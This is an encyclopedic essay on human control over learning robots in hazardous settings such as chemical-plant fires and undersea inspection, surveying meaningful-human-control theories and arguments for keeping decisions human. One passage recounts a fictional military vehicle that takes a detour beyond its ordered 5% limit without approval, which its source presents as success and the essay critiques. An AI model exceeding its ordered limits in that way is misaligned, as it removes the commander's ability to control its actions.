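# Human authority over self-learning systems in hazardous settings

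## Learning machines in dangerous places and the people in charge of them

Human authority over self-learning systems in hazardous settings is a subject in robotics, safety engineering, law and ethics. It concerns machines that learned their behaviour from data or experience and that act with some independence in places where errors can kill, such as disaster sites, the deep sea, nuclear reactors, chemical plants, roads, aircraft and battlefields. *Self-Learning Systems in Hostile-to-Life Environments* (2019), from Plattform Lernende Systeme, an expert network that Germany's research ministry set up in 2017, gives the usual reasons for using machines in such places: less risk for personnel, faster responses, and missions that would otherwise cost far more or never happen. But these machines make decisions that people would otherwise make, so somebody has to settle which decisions to reserve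 for people.

Authority here means the recognised right to make a decision, not the ability to carry it out. A mission commander on shore may have the right to recall an underwater robot but no way to reach it.

### Learning before and after deployment

A learning system is a machine whose behaviour comes from training rather than step-by-step instructions. For example, an engineer who wants a robot to recognise roads feeds pictures to a learning algorithm, which adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model picks out roads reliably. She can then freeze the model, so that its numbers stay fixed while the robot is in use, or let the robot keep learning in operation, so that new data continues to change the model.

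*Kompetent im Einsatz* (Beyerer et al., 2021), a white paper from the same German network, uses the road example to explain the benefit and risk of the second option. Learning from new pictures during a mission can improve the robot's ability to recognize roads, but it can also make the robot forget what it had already learned. For that reason, developers often prefer to train it beforehand.

European law treats learning in operation as optional. Under the EU's AI Act an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain that "may" means a system can lack this ability and still count as AI. Where it has the ability, the same input can produce a different result next month. The Commission also keeps adaptiveness apart from autonomy, which is sensible, because either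 can occur without the other. A frozen model can drive a car with nobody in it. An intelligent prosthesis can learn while its wearer stays in control. (The vocabulary is a trap here. The Commission uses "self-learning" only for change during use, whereas the German network's English texts apply the word to learning systems in general.)

Most deployed systems are frozen, meaning they no longer learn. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) describes this practice as "train-then-fix" and traces it through the history of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from a reward signal. Its examples include controllers for stratospheric balloons and for tokamaks, the machines that hold fusion plasma. Robot developers also typically freeze the models that turn camera images and verbal instructions into movements once they deploy them, according to *Dejavu* (2025).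 Healthcare Dive reported in late 2024 that AI medical devices on the US market were "locked", meaning their algorithms could not change over time.

Behdin and colleagues want robots to keep learning after deployment, because a fixed policy gradually becomes less suitable as parts wear out, surroundings change, and situations arise that were not in the training data. They cite two systems that already learn this way. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day, and each cycle of release and data collection takes one and a half to two hours. In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced a matching algorithm that updates itself from the outcomes of its own matches. The Lyft team wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and tested it at length before the full rollout. Both systems illustrate the technique well, but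 they are weak examples for a reactor or a fire, where an error can do more harm than a bad code suggestion that a programmer ignores.

Some robots fall between fixed and self-learning systems. *Dejavu* describes a robot whose main model stays frozen while an added module stores past runs, retrieves the relevant ones and uses them to correct the model's actions. The robot's behaviour changes, not necessarily for the better, even though its model does not. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) includes simulated trials of a robot with a frozen control policy and a changing memory. In one task, its success rate was 61% across the deployment, but only 6% when it was tested from new starting positions with the memory it had built up by the hundredth trial. This result comes from a single run and deserves little weight, but it is enough to show that a machine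 with a frozen model may not behave next month as it did in testing.

### Two kinds of danger

Autonomy is a machine's ability to perform its task from what it senses and the state it is in, without human intervention. It comes in degrees. A hazardous setting, for its part, can be hazardous in two ways, and the white paper's classification covers the first. Beyerer and colleagues sort hostile environments by what they do to people:

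1. Places where strain and danger grow the longer a person stays, such as areas with radiation, high altitudes, shallow water or extreme noise.
2. Places that people can enter only with special protective equipment, such as space, deep water or extreme heat.
3. Places where the risk to a person is unacceptably high, such as buildings about to collapse or explode, war zones and special police operations.

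The categories overlap, with contaminated ground appearing under both of the first two headings. The list includes war zones, but the working group behind it considered only civil uses.

A suburban street fits none of the three types, but it becomes a hazardous setting when a machine's error can kill a pedestrian. Road and aviation regulators mostly deal with this second kind of danger. In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, with common safety requirements and a shared method of validation, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Beyerer and colleagues compare road traffic, which mostly follows rules and regularities but is full of other people, with the seabed. The seabed has few bystanders, but engineers know little about it in advance and can hardly get to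 the machine when something goes wrong.

The two dangers affect the question of human control differently. If a machine is held back from a collapsing building, a person may go in instead, whereas holding back a driverless taxi usually makes someone late. Some places, such as a burning chemical plant, have both dangers at once.

### A robot among firefighters and a robot on the seabed

That plant is the first of the white paper's two main examples, both taken from earlier scenarios by the network. In Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Immediate Assistance during Rescue Missions* (2019), the plant's fire brigade arrives and cannot tell whether the building will collapse or whether gas is leaking. Drones and ground robots survey the site, identify hazardous substances and look for victims. The network's longer report, *Lernende Systeme in lebensfeindlichen Umgebungen* (2019), gives more detail.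 The drones photograph the site in several spectral ranges and measure pollutants and air currents so that the incident command can forecast where the fumes will drift. Ground robots scout routes and monitor the physical condition of rescuers and victims. People near the machines communicate with them by speech and gesture, and specialists in a control centre can view the robots' sensor data. Meanwhile, learning algorithms use the incoming data and hints from the humans to change how the robots behave.

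The second example takes place at the foot of an offshore wind turbine, up to 50 metres down. In Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Unter Wasser autonom unterwegs* (2019), a ship releases an underwater vehicle, which finds its way to the turbine by landmarks such as pipelines, inspects the foundation and does small jobs. For a larger repair it requests specialised vehicles or divers. It too learns on the way. Afterwards it can stay in an underwater dock, where software continues to optimise its behaviour using data from the dive. In the longer report, the vehicle's propulsion fails, it sends a request for help, and two other vehicles carry it back to base. After the control centre has transmitted the mission data, the people in charge may have only brief contact with the vehicle until it returns.

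Beyerer and colleagues conclude from this that the two settings need different machines. Speed matters most in a rescue, and firefighters are there to do what the robot cannot, so the robot may only need to take over a few well-defined parts of the job. The undersea vehicle has to cope alone with whatever it finds, and it needs broader abilities and a high degree of autonomy because water blocks most communication.

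Both are scenarios. In 2019 the network expected them to become feasible in about four to six years. Two years later, Beyerer and colleagues wrote that most robots in hostile environments were still largely remote-controlled, with some assistance functions. The firefighting assistant that Schrön, Heisel and Pfleging propose in *FAR* is also a concept. It would detect hazards, track personnel and support the incident commander's decisions.

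### "At any time"

In the white paper, a human defines the mission, holds operational authority, can intervene at any time and carries the responsibility. The machine keeps checking whether it is competent for its current task and hands over to the human when it is not. The English summary, *Competent in use* (Beyerer et al., 2021), states the governing rule: "as much autonomy as possible – only as much human intervention as necessary".

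Two arguments support the rule. First, the more a robot can do alone, the less often a person has to enter the danger zone. Second, human attention is limited. An operator who has to steer one robot during a search of several unstable buildings cannot look after five.

The slogan favours autonomy more than the reasoning behind it does. Beyerer and colleagues make it a condition that people have already settled the ethical and legal questions and defined "possible" and "necessary" accordingly. The rule therefore cannot help decide which choices a machine may make, because it applies only after someone has decided. Their reason for placing a human at the top is also provisional. They allow that a more capable technical system could in principle supervise the machine on site, but reject the idea because neither competent enough systems nor a legal and ethical framework for them existed when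 they wrote.

The promise that the human can intervene at any time is harder to keep, because it depends on a communication channel that the white paper's own diagram marks as subject to interference, limited bandwidth and signal delay. In space missions, an operator with enough bandwidth and a lag of milliseconds can steer a robot by hand, supervise it or leave it alone. As the lag grows, the operator first loses the ability to steer, and at a lag of hours only full autonomy is possible. Operators of the Mars Exploration Rovers worked with delays of tens of minutes.

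Beyerer and colleagues see the difficulty and write that, where the link is too poor for useful intervention, it can be better to keep the machine's autonomy high even though the human is more competent at that moment. That is probably right as engineering, but it gives the machine the most freedom where a person can do least to correct it. For the undersea robot, "at any time" is limited to the orders before the dive, the review after it, and any contact in between, although the human is responsible for the whole trip.

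### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers use three terms for the human's position. A person is "in the loop" when the machine cannot take an action until that person approves it. A person "on the loop" watches while the machine acts and can step in. Humans are "out of the loop" when nobody approves the machine's actions or can stop them.

*Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025) offers a fair illustration of the difference between humans in the loop and on the loop, though it doesn't use those terms. At its third level, software plans what the mission should do next and submits the plan to humans for approval. At the fourth, it carries out the plan and reports the results, and humans review its decisions on a regular schedule. Whether those humans are on the loop depends on the schedule. Someone who reads on Friday about a manoeuvre made on Tuesday was out of the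 loop when it happened. In aviation, the EU regulator, EASA, has extended its draft guidance on AI to "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or not present at all during the operation.

The third level of the spacecraft scale also oddly combines two degrees of human control. The software needs the operator's approval for mission plans, but it already acts on its own plans for handling faults.

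### Why one number is not enough

Scales of this sort are common. Carmakers use six levels, from no automation to a car that can drive itself anywhere, and the best-known general scale runs from 1, where a human makes every decision, to 10, where the computer does. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. According to *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), they split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Each function is rated separately on the scale from 1 to 10.

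Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators of complex systems, agree with an earlier critic that models like this one may not describe what such operators do, and that their predictions can fail to match real life. This is a reason not to use the model's four numbers to forecast an operator's performance, but they can still be used to record who decides what.

In this example, a ground robot at the chemical plant has cameras, gas sensors and an arm that can close valves. The fire brigade can set it up in two ways. Both arrangements are fairly ordinary, though the numbers are invented.

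| Function | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 9: the robot points its own sensors | 5: the robot proposes a view, a firefighter approves it |
| Analysis | 8: the robot locates the leak | 3: the robot marks possible leaks, a firefighter judges which is real |
| Decision | 2: the robot lists valves, the incident commander picks one | 9: the robot picks the valve and the moment |
| Action | 7: the robot closes the valve and reports it | 9: the robot closes the valve and seldom reports it |

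Both columns average 6.5, so a brochure could truthfully give the robot the same level of autonomy in each setting. But the commander is in the loop for the choice that can hurt someone only in setting A. If she knows that closing a certain valve will send pressure into a hall where technicians are still working, she can leave it open. In setting B, she finds out after the valve has closed, even though that setting looks more closely supervised because firefighters are busy with the robot for much of the time.

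## What makes human control meaningful

The firefighters in setting B approve camera views all day but have no say over the valve. Even a person who approves every valve operation has no real say if she has one second to decide or does not know what the robot's reading means. What she lacks is usually called "meaningful human control". Most people who write about autonomous machines favour it but disagree about what it is.

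### From weapons to cars and surgery

The phrase began in a campaign about weapons. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, credits it to Richard Moyes of Article 36, a London non-governmental organisation. In 2013 Moyes called on the British government to regulate weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, and he wanted a robust definition of "meaningful human control over individual attacks" at the centre of that effort. A year later the idea was a central theme of UN talks on such weapons, according to Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*. States showed more interest in it than in calls for a ban. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, explain this partly by how easy the idea is to grasp without technical knowledge, which gave governments a "common language for discussion". (The UN group has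 since switched to "context-appropriate human judgment and control".)

Researchers later applied the phrase to civilian machines. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, finds some of the most developed civilian work in automated driving, where the driver gives the car some of the control. Surgery has needed the concept less so far, because the surgeon still directs the robot by hand and can override it immediately.

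### Why a button is not enough

In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for diplomats, Roff and Moyes (2016) base the demand for meaningful human control on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that someone who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts her, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not control the machine in any substantive sense.

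Suppose a light comes on whenever a weapon's software finds a target, and the operator presses the button to fire every time. An engineer could replace her with a wire from the light to the trigger, and the weapon would fire the same shots.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes subtler failures, in which a person has some influence over a system but lacks meaningful control. She may be able to influence one part of the system but not the part that matters most morally. She may also make a real difference to the outcome but be unable to respond properly under the circumstances, or misjudge what the machine can do. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* adds that the way a system presents information can bias an operator, who already tends to go along with the machine.

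Roff and Moyes list what human control needs instead:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the place of use;
- timely human action, with the possibility of timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

They are flexible about the intervention. "Timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, and another system may do the intervening.

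### Three cases

Three invented cases help to tell the accounts apart:

- An undersea robot inspects the foundation of a wind turbine for six hours with no link to its ship.
- A learning system monitors a chemical plant and proposes closing valves. An operator has to approve or reject an alert every few seconds.
- Engineers retrained a plant-inspection robot last night and did not tell the operator who uses it this morning.

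The verdicts below come from applying each account's criteria to these cases, which its authors do not discuss.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if it came from a decision process that responds to reasons and is their own. A severe phobia can stop someone from responding to reasons, and brainwashing makes the process someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the human's decision process, and from this they derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

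One condition, which they call tracking, requires the system to be demonstrably and verifiably "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software or hardware lie between a person and the final effect.

The other condition for meaningful human control is tracing. At least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects its use may have. She must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards her because of those effects and her role.

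Tracking depends on what the system would do in other circumstances, so a good record does not prove it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that always told wolves from huskies. It had learned to look for snow, the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A robot that stopped for every worker during testing might be responding only to their orange jackets.

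The relevant reasons can belong to someone other than the operator. An automated car should follow the traffic rules set by the public authority rather than one driver's private reading of them. The reasons can also be bad. If an officer knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, and gets the unlawful attack she wanted, the attack was under meaningful human control. People can also make it easier for a system to track the relevant reasons by changing its surroundings. For example, a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may be acceptable if cyclists have separate lanes.

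Tracing can go back to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to steer when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink.

The undersea robot can therefore be under meaningful human control if somebody knows its limits and accepts responsibility before the launch, and if the robot responds properly when, for example, a diver appears. These conditions are hard to meet on a little-known seabed, though the crew could keep divers away for the day.

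A plant can be under meaningful human control even if the alert operator who presses the button contributes nothing to that control. Both conditions for meaningful control hold if the software responds to the right reasons and the engineer who set its thresholds understands it and accepts that she will answer for it.

For the retrained robot, tracing depends largely on the engineer. It requires only one suitable person, and she could be that person even though the operator knows nothing about the retraining. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how tracing can fail with weapons. The programmers know the machine's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the machine, so nobody meets the whole condition. Retraining a robot overnight without telling anyone can easily lead to the same failure in a chemical plant.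 Tracking is also in doubt, because it has to be demonstrable and the old test results apply to the robot as it was before retraining.

### Four properties and nine principles

Two philosophical conditions do not give an engineer much to build. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turn them into four properties of a system made up of people and machines:

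1. It has an explicit "moral operational design domain", and the machine stays inside it. Carmakers already specify the conditions in which their automation can drive. This domain also covers what the system ought to do. A hammer can serve as a weapon, but it ought not to.
2. The people and the machine have appropriate and compatible representations of each other, the task and the surroundings. If the driver thinks the car is steering while the software leaves the steering to the driver, nobody steers.
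3. The relevant people have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility. Ability should be at least as great as authority, and authority at least as great as responsibility.
4. Explicit links connect the machine's actions to human decisions. Anyone who makes a morally loaded decision knows at the time that she is responsible for it, and investigators can later find the human decisions behind any consequence.

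The third property best addresses the problem of the button. A driver may have final authority over an automated car but have lost track of the road or let her driving skills fade through disuse. A manager may have the final say on hiring but merely approve the software's recommendations.

By this standard, the operator who handles the alerts lacks meaningful control if the company holds her responsible for decisions she has no time to make, however good the software is. The company can fix this by giving her fewer alerts or by moving the responsibility to the people who set the thresholds. The retrained robot is not under meaningful control either, whatever the engineer knows, because the operator's understanding of it is out of date. This standard is stricter than tracing and better suited to a hazardous plant, where the operator may be standing next to the robot.

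It is harder to say whether the undersea robot is under meaningful human control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want people to be able to influence the machine throughout its operation, but nobody can influence this robot while it has no communications link. A lenient reading would hold the crew responsible only for what it could decide before the dive, which fits the rule that responsibility should not exceed ability.

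Calvert draws nine principles from work on defence, driving and healthcare. Tracking and tracing are two of them. The other seven are:

- distinguish the people and machines close to the operation ("proximal") from designers, regulators and society ("distal");
- treat the machine, its users and the institutions around it as one system;
- use the concept both to design systems and to evaluate those already in use;
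- keep updating the machine and the people, at both distances;
- involve a broad range of stakeholders;
- spell out how human and machine share control;
- build in redundancy.

Calvert notes that the earlier theory did not include redundancy. Redundancy helps the undersea robot most, because a separate onboard safeguard can act where no person can. The alert operator is assigned a role but cannot carry it out, so somebody further away would have to exercise control.

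Calvert's framework pairs system updates with user training, but the engineers retrained the robot without training its users. Calvert also counts a machine's own learning as a way to improve control, because he assumes that a learning car gets better at following human reasons. That assumption is optimistic, since robots can forget what they knew when they learn on the job.

### Live supervision or a bounded mission

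The legal scholar O'Connell and the philosopher Asaro hold that a human must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Roorda thinks nobody has to be involved at that stage if commanders have followed a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who discuss all three scholars, agree with Roorda that people can exercise control from far away and in advance. But they doubt that commanders understand autonomous weapons well enough for the procedure to work.

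Wood calls the demand for live control over every attack a "ban in disguise", because it would also exclude machines that few people object to, such as anti-missile defences that often fire without a person in or on the loop. He proposes setting limits beforehand instead. For example, an anti-tank weapon that works by radar, sound and ground vibration may be able to distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Its users can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be driving.

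Wood distinguishes machines that extend a person's will from machines to which people offload it. A soldier extends his will through a weapon if he knows it well enough to foresee and limit what it will do, even if he cannot reach it after launch. An analyst who defers to software offloads her will, even if she formally makes every decision. The undersea robot therefore passes Wood's test and the alert operator fails it, the reverse of what the near-time rule seems to imply. The retrained robot fails because its user no longer knows its limits. Wood's defence of unsupervised machines also excludes systems that learn in the field.

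Wood's word "disguise" is unfair to Human Rights Watch, which he quotes as saying that only a ban can effectively guarantee such control. He also quotes Roff, a critic of these weapons, as saying that the term was never an argument for direct physical control. A more serious objection to Wood is that the safety of a bounded mission depends on how well the planner knows the place. Planners can find out when farmers work, but they know much less about the seabed. A planner who relies on software to locate the tanks may also have already handed over the decision that matters. A contributor to the blog of the ICRC (2018), the Red Cross committee concerned with the laws of war, doubted that people embedded in such systems are well equipped to keep control, because the technology shapes how they think about force.

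Still, Wood is right about the undersea robot. To require live supervision there is to forbid the dive.

| Account | Undersea robot | Alert operator | Retrained robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-time human decision | Fails | Passes on its face | Passes on its face |
| Roff and Moyes's elements | Passes if an onboard system can intervene | Fails | Fails: user lacks accurate information |
| Tracking and tracing | Can pass | Can pass, thanks to the engineers | Depends on the engineer and new tests |
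| Four properties | Fails on a strict reading | Fails on ability | Fails on representations |
| Calvert's principles | Can pass with redundancy | Needs control from further away | Fails: no user training |
| Wood's bounded mission | Passes | Fails | Fails |

Only the rule that counts human decisions without asking what the human knows clearly passes the retrained robot.

### Is it too vague to test?

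Liu and Xu report that "meaningful human control" has no universally accepted definition. Roff and Moyes deliberately left the term open, and say that "meaningful" mainly signals that people still have to agree on the term's content. This openness was useful in the Geneva talks but is less useful for laboratory testing.

Individual accounts of meaningful human control are arguably more precise than the slogan. An inspector can ask to see the written design domain, or check whether a log connects a closed valve to a human decision. Calvert describes a model that scores how far each person involved with an automated car can exert meaningful control. But Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that tracing deliberately leaves open how much understanding is enough, which could mean knowing how the system usually behaves or having expert knowledge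 of its inner logic.

Kozlovski's main objection is that reasons sometimes do not favour a single action. This limits what a test of tracking can show, but does not make the test pointless. For example, a rescue robot may be able to take a fast route to a casualty or a slower one that is safer for the firefighters behind it. If neither route is better overall, a tester cannot mark either choice wrong. She can still check that the robot avoids routes that the reasons clearly rule out, and the fire brigade can settle the remaining choices beforehand or reserve them for itself.

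### Control and responsibility in one bundle

Another complaint is that the concept confuses controlling a machine with being answerable for it. Wood imagines an office thermostat that he can set only in the morning. A colleague who falls ill in the cold is coming to visit, and Wood forgets to allow for this. The thermostat does not track this moral reason, but Wood still controls it and has only neglected a duty. Likewise, someone who fires blindly into the air controls the gun, though negligently.

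Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately tie control to responsibility. To avoid a responsibility gap, they want the kind of control that makes it fair to hold someone responsible, and merely causing an outcome is not enough for that. Kozlovski applies the point to the Uber test car that killed the pedestrian Elaine Herzberg in 2018. Naming the safety driver as the responsible person would not satisfy the tracing condition, because she would also have needed relevant training and a system that made it feasible to act.

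That is a good reason to study control and responsibility together, but a single verdict on both can hide which one is missing. Once the undersea robot has left, nobody can change what it does, though somebody can still fairly be held responsible for sending it. A better communication link would fix that lack of control, but it wouldn't help an operator who hasn't been told about the retraining.

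### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want to replace the term "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command", at least for armed forces. They argue that "control" suits machines with little autonomy and leads to micromanagement, which is slow and depends on communication links that an enemy can jam. In their view, a human commander should state the purpose and limits of a mission and leave the execution to the machine, as many Western armies do with their officers. Devitt had used "meaningful human command" in 2023 for a different idea, modelled on the instructions that patients leave for their future medical care.

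This dispute is partly about terminology. Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as direct oversight and intervention, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had already allowed for control exercised in advance. They also differ on substance, because Hepworth and colleagues place accountability with the military unit as a whole, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires at least one accountable individual.

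If meaningful control is defined as command, the undersea robot is under human control as long as its orders are clear. The alert operator does not have meaningful control under this definition, because he or she supervises at the machine's pace and sets no purpose or limits. The retrained robot also falls outside the definition, because the commander's confidence has to rest on training and certification of the version in use.

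Their fictional example shows where the idea is weak. A commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in an autonomous ground vehicle and orders it to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle's message does not get through, so it takes the detour without a reply. The commander learns of this partway through the detour and approves.

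The commander approved the detour only after it was under way, and the vehicle exceeded the 5% limit when nobody could enforce it. Hepworth and colleagues present this as the system working well, and the detour may have been the right choice. But a better order would also specify what the vehicle should do if no answer comes, for example take any detour of up to 10% and otherwise wait.

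## Arguments for keeping a decision human, and against

Definitions of meaningful control describe what control must be like, but not why a fire brigade should keep a particular decision, such as closing a valve, for a person. The main reasons concern responsibility, unfamiliar conditions, irreversible errors and dignity. Each rests on premises that a critic can accept or reject separately.

### Who answers for the harm

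The argument from responsibility runs like this:

1. When a machine does serious harm, somebody should be answerable for it.
2. Nobody is fairly answerable for what they could neither foresee nor control.
3. A learning system can do harm that nobody could foresee or control.
4. So people should not leave decisions that can do serious harm to a learning system.

Most of the reasoning comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Normally, he writes, the manufacturer specifies what a machine will do, and an operator who uses it as specified takes over responsibility along with control. For example, someone who burns their house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

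Learning upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that films each stretch of ground, records how hard it was to cross, and uses these records to choose its route. The rover drives into a hole, though the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the rover relied on experience it gained on Mars. This is a responsibility gap, a harm for which it would be unfair to hold anyone answerable. Matthias thinks the problem is especially serious for machines that learn by trial and error while in use, because errors are part of how they learn and no programmer can remove them beforehand. In another of his examples, a pet robot learns that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a child.

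Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the argument to war. He imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The programmers may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong target, and they could not predict what it would learn. The officer who launched it did not choose the target. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer in a way that matters morally. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone who can answer for the deaths in it, and concludes that using such weapons would be wrong. Matthias, by contrast, thinks society cannot do without learning machines and will have to find a way to deal with the responsibility gap.

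Some serious harms may not need anyone to answer for them. Matthias himself describes a technician who steers a rover from Earth, with a signal delay of 20 minutes, and loses it in a sandstorm. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, add the example of a bridge that collapses after rain of a severity engineers expect once in 300 years. If they built it to a reasonable standard, nobody is at fault for the deaths. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war as well, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to hold responsible. His reply seems fair, but it limits the argument to machines that routinely produce such harms.

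Other critics deny that answerability requires foresight. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against it. He uses Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but the parents can demand that he explain what happened and show that he took care, and it would be callous of him to shrug it off. If the lorry drives itself, Kiener finds too many answerable people rather than too few, since engineers, testers, compliance officers and users all played a part. He admits that having so many is hard to deal with in practice. Answerability also provides less than some people want from responsibility, since an explanation may help a family without giving a court anyone to punish.

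Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for what the machine does. Sparrow's worry that it is unfair to hold an officer responsible for a machine the officer can't control applies here too, because accepting responsibility doesn't give the person control. Volunteering makes this less unfair, but only if the person knows the risks and is free to refuse.

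The most damaging objection is that people who deploy a machine can foresee the risk, even if they cannot foresee the particular act. Sparrow compares armed robots to child soldiers, who act independently but are too young to be fully responsible. Simpson and Müller reply that the commanders who arm children are plainly responsible for the killings that follow, just as it is negligent to give a learner the car keys and let her drive off alone. In their view, whoever deploys a robot that is not quite competent is likewise responsible for what it does.

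Sparrow had considered a similar reply, which compares the weapon to artillery because an officer who orders a bombardment accepts that some shells will miss. Sparrow allows that this may work for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But if a machine really chooses its own targets, he thinks, the officer did not make the choice and should not take the blame for it.

Much therefore depends on whether knowing a system's error rate is enough to settle who is responsible for its errors. Matthias thinks it is not, because knowing that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance does not settle who is responsible for the one that fails. Simpson and Müller base their account on such rates. They call the reliability that a system ought to have its "tolerance level", and set it by weighing the system's value against its cost and the consequences of failures, taking into account who bears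 those consequences. Suppose the tolerance level for a malaria drug allows hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000. A single patient's hallucinations do not show whether the drug meets that standard. If it does, its makers may owe the patient compensation, but they are not to blame for selling it.

For a frozen model, Simpson and Müller have the better argument, because engineers can measure how often it fails and whoever deploys it can know the risk they are taking. If the model keeps learning, last month's measurement may no longer describe it, and the worry about responsibility returns. Testing the model again or stopping it from changing would address that worry better than having a person approve each action. Sparrow himself points out that a fighter pilot who relies on software to tell friend from foe makes the final decision, yet someone still has to answer for the software's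 mistake.

Explanations and a sense of duty can be missing as well as blame. *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) adopts a list of four gaps from Santoni de Sio and Mecacci. In one, citizens may be unable to get an explanation of a public agency's decision. In another, designers and users may not know or care about their duties regarding the machine. A person who approves outputs she cannot explain closes neither gap.

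### Conditions outside the training

The argument from novelty concerns competence:

1. What a machine has learned is reliable only in conditions similar to those it learned from.
2. Hazardous settings keep producing other conditions.
3. People cope better than machines with conditions that are new to them.
4. So a person should decide when conditions are new.

Matthias's rover relies on similar-looking ground being similar to drive on. That is a reasonable assumption, but it fails where a thin crust covers a hole. Half-collapsed buildings and burning plants are full of such surprises, so the claim about hazardous settings is hard to dispute. But how quickly a machine's competence runs out depends on the machine and on how varied its training was, and a fire brigade has to find out by testing its robot on rubble the robot has not encountered before.

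Matthias thinks that machines in changing surroundings need to learn while they operate, but learning by trial and error involves making mistakes. In one of his examples, a lift's mistake makes an executive wait half an hour and miss a meeting. The same method could kill people if it were used in a reactor.

The weakest premise in the argument for human control is that people can handle unfamiliar situations. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing Max airliners crashed, killing 346 people. According to Calvert and colleagues, a new automatic control system had faulty sensors, and the pilots did not know their aircraft had the system, did not understand it, and did not manage to intervene. The system was not a learning one, but the crashes show that a human backup may be of little use when the machine itself is unfamiliar.

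The comparison is more even at sea. Calvert and colleagues report that Wróbel and colleagues (2017) reviewed 100 shipping accidents and judged that, had the ships been autonomous, groundings would have been less likely. But the consequences of a grounding or fire would have been worse, they judged, because nobody would have been on board to deal with it. These judgements are about hypothetical ships, but they are a reason to consider separately who should steer and who should handle emergencies, since people may be worse at the first and better at the second.

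In practice, someone or something also has to notice that conditions are new, and a machine that checks its own competence can miss this. The wolf classifier that relied on snow could have given its wrong answers high confidence scores, and nobody would have had a reason to step in.

### Errors that nobody can undo

A third argument concerns what a mistake costs:

1. Nobody can undo some errors.
2. A second judge who does not share the first one's mistakes will catch some of these errors in time.
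3. The errors caught outweigh the cost of the delay and of false alarms.
4. So a second judge should check the action first.

Whether the errors caught outweigh the costs is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a robot in a burning plant proposes to flood a hall with carbon dioxide, which would put out the fire and kill anyone still inside. The incident commander can check first. All the numbers here are invented:

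- The robot has missed people in the hall in 1 case out of 100 (*p* = 0.01), and flooding would then kill two of them (*L* = 2).
- The commander catches 80% of these mistakes (*c* = 0.8).
- She wrongly stops 5% of the correct proposals (*w* = 0.05), and each wrong stop costs 0.1 lives on average because the fire spreads (*B* = 0.1).
- Her check takes a minute, which adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance that a tank explodes and kills five people. The delay therefore costs 0.005 lives (*D* = 0.005).

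The check is worth its delay if

*p* × *c* × *L* > *D* + (1 − *p*) × *w* × *B*

The left side is 0.01 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.016 lives. The right side is 0.005 + 0.99 × 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.010. The check therefore saves about six lives per thousand such decisions. If the danger from the tank grows steadily, the check is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 2.2 minutes.

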